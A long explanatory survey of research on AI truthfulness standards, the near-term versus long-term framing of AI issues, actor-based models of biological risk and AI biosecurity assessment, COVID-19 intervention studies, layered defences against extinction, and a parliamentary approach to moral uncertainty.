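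An unpublished draft, described in the comments on the authors' summary of *Truthful AI*, included a scoring rule. The draft treated one definite falsehood as much worse than four statements that are each 75 per cent true, although adding up their degrees of falsehood would make them equal. It therefore raised each statement's degree of falsehood to the fourth power. The definite falsehood scores 1, while the other four statements together score 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016. The choice of four was a guess based on a few examples, but someone would have to make decisions of this kind before a truthfulness standard could work.

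#### Who would judge?

The authors proposed two functions, which new or existing institutions could perform. *Certification bodies* would assess whether a system was reliably truthful, if possible before its release. *Adjudication bodies* would rule on particular statements that someone had challenged. Industry could set up these bodies, or governments could create them by law.

*Truthful AI* warned in its abstract that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI systems' truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Larks doubted that the result of such evaluation would differ much from a dominant ideology silencing its rivals. Platforms had already suppressed claims about COVID-19 for contradicting official advice that was itself often wrong. Larks also thought it would not help to let AI systems discuss controversial topics with a warning attached, because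 people disagree about what is controversial.

A dispute in the comments shows how hard it could be to judge whether statements are true. One commenter complained that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had treated two sweeping claims differently. It took literally Donald Trump's claim that there were no guns and called it false, but treated Joe Biden's claim that vaccinated people cannot spread the coronavirus as an exaggeration. A defender of the paper replied that more precise rules could reduce such bias, and rated Trump's claim as somewhat worse because he had added the word "whatsoever". The first commenter countered that "cannot" is stronger because it rules out even the possibility, but their close attention to the wording did not settle the disagreement.

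A more persuasive reply was that any institution that judges truth will make some mistakes, so it should be judged by its overall record compared with the alternatives. Most questions people ask are not politically contested, and AI systems were getting many of those wrong too. GPT-3, for example, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A standard that covered only settled matters of fact would still have been useful, and would have given a captured evaluator less to distort.

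To guard against capture, *Truthful AI* suggested having several evaluation bodies, or decentralized ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. A commenter thought this too optimistic, arguing that nearly all influential evaluators were already captured to some degree and that the best reason to have many was that one might escape. Replies on the paper's Alignment Forum page added that standards could be voluntary, with users choosing among competing evaluators. That would make censorship harder, but it could also let each political camp pick an evaluator that agreed with it.

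The most serious objection concerned trust. People learn to ignore AI systems that talk obvious nonsense, but if a biased official body certifies those systems, people will believe falsehoods they would otherwise have doubted. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a question-and-answer thread with the authors, someone asked how they would weigh this harm against the benefits of greater trust. The authors argued, in part, that some form of regulation was perhaps inevitable once AI falsehoods became common and harmful, so the choice was between considered standards and hasty ones. This is a good reason to study the subject early, but it does not show that certification would do more good than harm.

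#### Policies in 2025 and 2026

A US executive order of July 2025 used wording close to the proposal's. It required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful when users seek facts and that acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. But it applied only to government purchases, set no test of negligence and created no independent adjudicator. It also required models to be ideologically neutral and named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma they must not favour. The order thus set a truth standard while taking a side in a political dispute, which is much what critics of *Truthful AI* had feared.

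Anthropic took the approach that the paper had advised against. Its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which in the paper's terms is a standard of honesty. It also asks Claude to be no more confident in its beliefs than the evidence supports. This partly closes the loophole by which a sincerely deluded model could count as honest, but Anthropic both trains the model and interprets the rule.

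### Near-term and long-term issues

Researchers who study the present harms of AI and those who worry about much more advanced systems have often treated each other as rivals. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in 2020 that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" made this worse by running together four separate questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the issue concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
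- **Impacts:** are the effects immediate, or do they last for generations?
- **Certainty:** is the issue well understood or speculative?
- **Extent:** does it affect particular groups or humanity as a whole?

An issue can be near-term on one of these dimensions and long-term on another. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of algorithmic discrimination, which exists now but could affect inequality far into the future.

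Larks found this unconvincing, arguing that categories exist to summarize and that a rough division is good enough if most issues fall clearly on one side or the other. Larks thought everyone would file algorithmic discrimination under "short-term", and knew of no confusion that the four dimensions would clear up. The paper's main example was a misreading of Nick Bostrom by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. According to Larks, Etzioni would have understood Bostrom better if he had relied on the usual stereotype of a long-term researcher.

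That reply is strong about Etzioni, but it works less well for the election example in *Artificial Canaries*. In that example, the technology was near, its effect on elections was disputed, and the damage to democratic institutions might have been lasting. Someone who applied either label to the problem would have missed part of it. The two labels also depend on how far off advanced AI seems, and AI has gained several of the abilities on Cremer and Whittlestone's list since 2020.

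## Biological risk and long-term priorities

Rules for AI were almost entirely new when the scholars began writing about them, but biological weapons had been regulated for decades. States agreed in 1925 not to use them in war, and a 1972 convention banned their development. The scholar Cassidy Nelson therefore joined an established field, and in 2020 she published two papers in one of its journals, *Health Security*.

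### Which actors matter most

*Who Should We Fear More*, which Nelson wrote with her FHI colleague Anders Sandberg, starts from the observation that biological harm takes several steps. Someone has to form a malicious or irresponsible intention and an idea, turn the idea into a physical agent, and release it. Failure at any one step ends the attempt.

Their model makes three assumptions about the people and organizations that might try. Their power, meaning resources and skill taken together, follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near certainty. The steps are also independent, so the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. If N actors each have a chance s of completing any one step, and the chain has k equally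 hard steps, the expected number of successes is

N × sᵏ.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

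With six steps, a successful actor is almost certainly strong, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones by a thousand to one, but with three steps the successful actor is more likely to be weak. Sandberg and Nelson reached the same two conclusions more generally. They would expect a powerful actor to be behind a biological event, but less powerful actors could quickly become the more likely source as technology removed steps. Where the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve.

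The paper's answer to the question in its title is governments for now, and biohackers and disgruntled postdocs later if the chain gets short enough. This tells us who would be responsible if an event happened. It does not give the probability of an event or how much damage each kind of actor would do.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, built on the point about the hardest step. Montague, who had posts at Johns Hopkins University and FHI, argued that finding out how a new organism would behave outside a laboratory is vastly harder than the other steps, because its behaviour depends mostly on the environment and nobody can calculate it from the organism's design. He concluded that only a well-resourced actor who meant to do harm could cause a global catastrophe this way, and that governments should look for the large traces such an actor's programme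 would leave instead of restricting access for large numbers of biologists. He presented this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who in his account had found that numerous weak actors made up most of the danger. But when their model includes the full chain of steps, it attributes more of the danger to strong actors, so the two conclusions are closer than he suggested. He based his estimate that the step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones on general principles, not measurements.

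*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an EA Forum post, takes the opposite view. It attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced people and groups, because many of them would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. In the model's terms, the author expects the chain to shorten. The disagreement matters in practice because the post recommends the kind of access controls that Montague wanted to play down, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on AI models.

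Neither side has much history to appeal to, because armies and terrorists have almost never carried out biological attacks. CGSR, the security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, discussed this at a 2026 workshop. It concluded in its summary that the near-total absence of attacks "has no good explanation", since technical barriers seem low (CGSR, 2026). The taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume, or other weapons may look more promising. This is a problem for any model that infers danger from ability. A power law describes how many actors have a given level of resources, but not how many of them want to use biological weapons.

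### How the chain model is used now

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an AI model is too dangerous, calculates risk by multiplying the number of actors, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm. AI raises the chance of success at individual stages of an attempt. The proposal also accounts for actors having more than one way to complete a stage, which the simple chain does not. If an actor can try two independent routes, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36 per cent, so a model with only one route would understate the risk.

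Using one success rate for everybody hides the differences between actors, a problem that Sandberg and Nelson had avoided. In the six-step row of the table, the average success rate across all 10,010 actors is about 0.05 per cent, but ten of them account for nearly all the expected successes. An AI model that helped only beginners could change the average as much as one that helped only governments, yet the two would call for quite different precautions.

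In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied a seven-step version of the chain to ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. They judged that it could make four of the seven steps easier, and cited Sandberg and Nelson for the claim that easing several steps effectively shortens the chain. They describe these judgements as subjective, but their legal finding is firmer. European Commission guidelines presume that an AI model is "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language. ESM3's training took ten times that many operations, but it generates proteins rather than language, so the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act do not appear to cover it. Nelson and a colleague, Sophie Rose, warned about loopholes of this kind in 2023.

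### Assessing AI and biotechnology together

Nelson's other 2020 paper, *Assessing the Risks Posed by the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, written with John O'Brien, was about how to assess such tools. It argued that health security specialists were unlikely to understand the combined risk by studying either field alone, because uncertainties multiply as technologies merge. O'Brien and Nelson set out what a good assessment would need and tried three published frameworks on examples from both fields. Each had strengths and limitations, so they suggested a hybrid. They also expected large benefits from combining the fields, including better disease surveillance and new medical countermeasures.

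The hybrid has not become standard. A 2024 review, *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*, found that frameworks for AI in the life sciences differed widely in which risks they covered and whether they could be used to weigh risks against benefits. Some had been produced without real experts in AI or the relevant biology, a problem that resembles O'Brien and Nelson's complaint about studying one field at a time.

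The most prominent official study since then, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), had a narrower aim. It examined what AI-enabled biological tools could do, and stated that it was not a formal risk assessment, which would also have to consider intent and other factors. It referred readers who wanted to go further to a framework the Academies had published in 2018, two years before O'Brien and Nelson's paper. As *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) explains, the study recommended deciding in advance which restrictions should follow if particular capabilities appear, and opposed blanket restrictions based on hypothetical capabilities. This approach resembles Cremer and Whittlestone's "canaries", but attaches a response to each.

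AI companies have already had to make such decisions. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk, partly because a RAND experiment with 45 participants found that teams with a language model and the internet did not plan significantly better than teams with the internet alone. That conclusion is out of date. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not shown the model could do this, but the burden of proof had shifted towards showing that it could not. The paper's advice to study the whole chain, instead of testing only the information a model can provide, has held up better than its conclusion about immediate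 risk.

Experts still disagree about how important knowledge is. According to the summary in Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that assessments overrate AI's power to lower barriers because they neglect tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice, and the difficulty of making separate stages work together. If she is right, the stages are not independent, and an actor who could manage each one separately might still fail to complete the whole process. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accepts that physical barriers and the need for tacit knowledge are reassuring at present, but warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools are already eroding them.

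Nelson returned to the question of which actors to fear in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson 2026), which criticized AI safety work for concentrating on a lone individual with a pandemic virus and neglecting states and terrorist groups. Hersman and Nelson also wanted separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread, because competence with one is weak evidence of competence with the others. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) had instead put capabilities that could lead to pandemics first. Because testing capacity is limited, that order is defensible if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters. Hersman and Nelson would reply that a smaller attack may be a rehearsal. They wanted governments to pool their classified intelligence about intentions with companies' data on how people use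 their models, which would supply the information about intent that the National Academies' study lacked.

### The COVID-19 study

*Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) compared 41 countries between January and May 2020. Its statistical model assumed that each measure reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, by a similar proportion everywhere, and estimated that proportion from reported cases and deaths. Closing schools and universities reduced it by an estimated 38 per cent (95 per cent interval 16 to 54), limiting gatherings to ten people by 42 per cent (17 to 60), and closing most nonessential face-to-face businesses by 27 per cent (−3 to 49). Adding a stay-at-home order to the other measures reduced it by only a further 13 per cent (−5 to 31).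 The last two intervals include no effect. The main difficulty is that governments often introduced several measures within days of each other, while frightened people were already changing their behaviour. For the same reason, the data could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities. A follow-up, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), found smaller effects in Europe's second wave, especially for closing schools, probably because precautions had made the places that remained open safer, so the first estimates were a poor guide to later waves. Of the *Science* paper's 19 authors, the one most likely to have been a scholar is Jan Kulveit, who led EpidemicForecasting, a project that the Future of Humanity Institute lists among the scholars' achievements. Lukas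 Finnveden, who was certainly a scholar, co-wrote the follow-up.

### Three layers of defence

Sandberg and Nelson's attacker has to succeed at every step. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, which Sandberg wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt and the scholar Max Daniel, applies similar arithmetic from the defenders' side. Humanity dies out only if three defences all fail. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps it from becoming global. *Resilience* lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover. In a pandemic, these might be laboratory safety, containment of the first outbreak, and communities that can live in isolation.

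The probability of extinction from a given danger is then the chance that prevention fails, times the chance that response fails once prevention has, times the chance that resilience fails after both. Suppose these are 10, 20 and 5 per cent:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Halving any one of the three gives 1 in 2,000, even though halving the second removes ten percentage points and halving the third only two and a half. Removing a single percentage point therefore reduces the total risk most where the chance of failure is already lowest. It reduces the total by a fifth if taken off the 5 per cent, but only by a twentieth if taken off the 20 per cent.

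Money therefore reduces the risk most where a proportional reduction in a layer's failure rate is cheapest. Suppose the first halving of any layer's failure rate costs £1 million and the second costs £2 million. A funder with £3 million could halve one layer's failure rate twice and cut the risk to a quarter, or halve all three once and cut it to an eighth. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg likewise concluded that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. But the case for spreading money depends on diminishing returns. If one layer stayed cheap to improve no matter how much people spent on it, the funder should put everything there.

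The authors also sorted dangers by how they get past each layer, because the right defence depends on the danger. For resilience, they asked how a global catastrophe could reach the last survivors. It might already be everywhere, travel with people, or involve an agent that deliberately seeks survivors out. It could also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment or destroying abilities that people need to survive. A remote refuge protects well against something that travels with people, but much less against an intelligent adversary.

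Multiplying the failure rates gives the right probability only if each rate is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. Multiplying ordinary averages can be badly misleading. If the averages are still 10, 20 and 5 per cent, but the world spends a tenth of the time in a crisis, such as a war between great powers, that raises the three rates to 50, 80 and 30 per cent, then the probability of extinction during a crisis is 12 per cent. The overall probability is about 1.2 per cent, twelve times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the crisis years. The paper allows for this by discussing *risk factors*, conditions that weaken the defences without threatening extinction themselves. In this example, preventing the crises would reduce the risk far more than halving any single layer's failure rate.

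Two other weaknesses are harder to repair. Work on one layer can damage another, as when research into treatments makes a laboratory accident more likely. Nobody has good estimates of resilience either, because humanity has never come close enough to failing at it to provide data. The model is better for identifying a neglected layer than for calculating how likely extinction is.

### A parliament of moral theories

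How much to spend on reducing extinction risk depends partly on the size of the risk and partly on how much the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct matter morally. Moral theories disagree about this, with some giving these people great weight and others none. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, a 2021 report by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, offers an approach for people who are unsure which theory to accept.

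Two simple ways to act under moral uncertainty have well-known faults. Following only the most probable moral theory ignores the others, even when far more is at stake according to them. Averaging the theories' verdicts, weighted by probability, requires a common scale for comparing them, and a theory that claims astronomical stakes can dominate the result however improbable it is. Newberry and Ord developed an alternative that Nick Bostrom had sketched in 2009. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's *credence* in it, which is how probable one thinks it is. The delegates bargain, trade votes and decide what to do.

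Suppose a foundation has 60 per cent credence in a theory that counts only people alive today, and 40 per cent in one that also counts future generations. In a parliament of 100 delegates, the present-day theory gets 60 and the long-term theory gets 40. The foundation must decide whether to fund a large health programme, which the present-day theory strongly favours and the long-term theory mildly opposes, and whether to build a refuge against global catastrophes, which the long-term theory strongly favours and the present-day theory mildly opposes. Each theory scores 10 if its delegates win the decision they care about more, and 1 if they win the other.

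The delegates are to behave as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, so that a minority's votes always have some value. Otherwise, the 60 delegates would win both votes and have no reason to bargain, and the parliament would simply choose whatever the most likely theory favours.

| What happens | Present-day theory's score | Long-term theory's score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wins both votes | 11 | 0 |
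| Each side votes for what it wants, with proportional chances | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| The two sides trade votes | 10 | 10 |

Under proportional chances both sides gain by trading, so the foundation funds the health programme and builds the refuge. Scores are compared only within each theory, so nobody has to decide whether a 10 under one is worth as much as a 10 under the other. The foundation doesn't have to draw lots either, because in Bostrom's version the delegates only imagine the lottery and the option with the most votes wins.

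The trick does not help when the delegates have nothing to trade. If the refuge were the only decision and no compromise were available, the 60 delegates would vote it down, even if they cared very little and the other 40 cared a great deal. A foundation could therefore reach different conclusions if it put its grants to the parliament one at a time rather than a whole year's at once.
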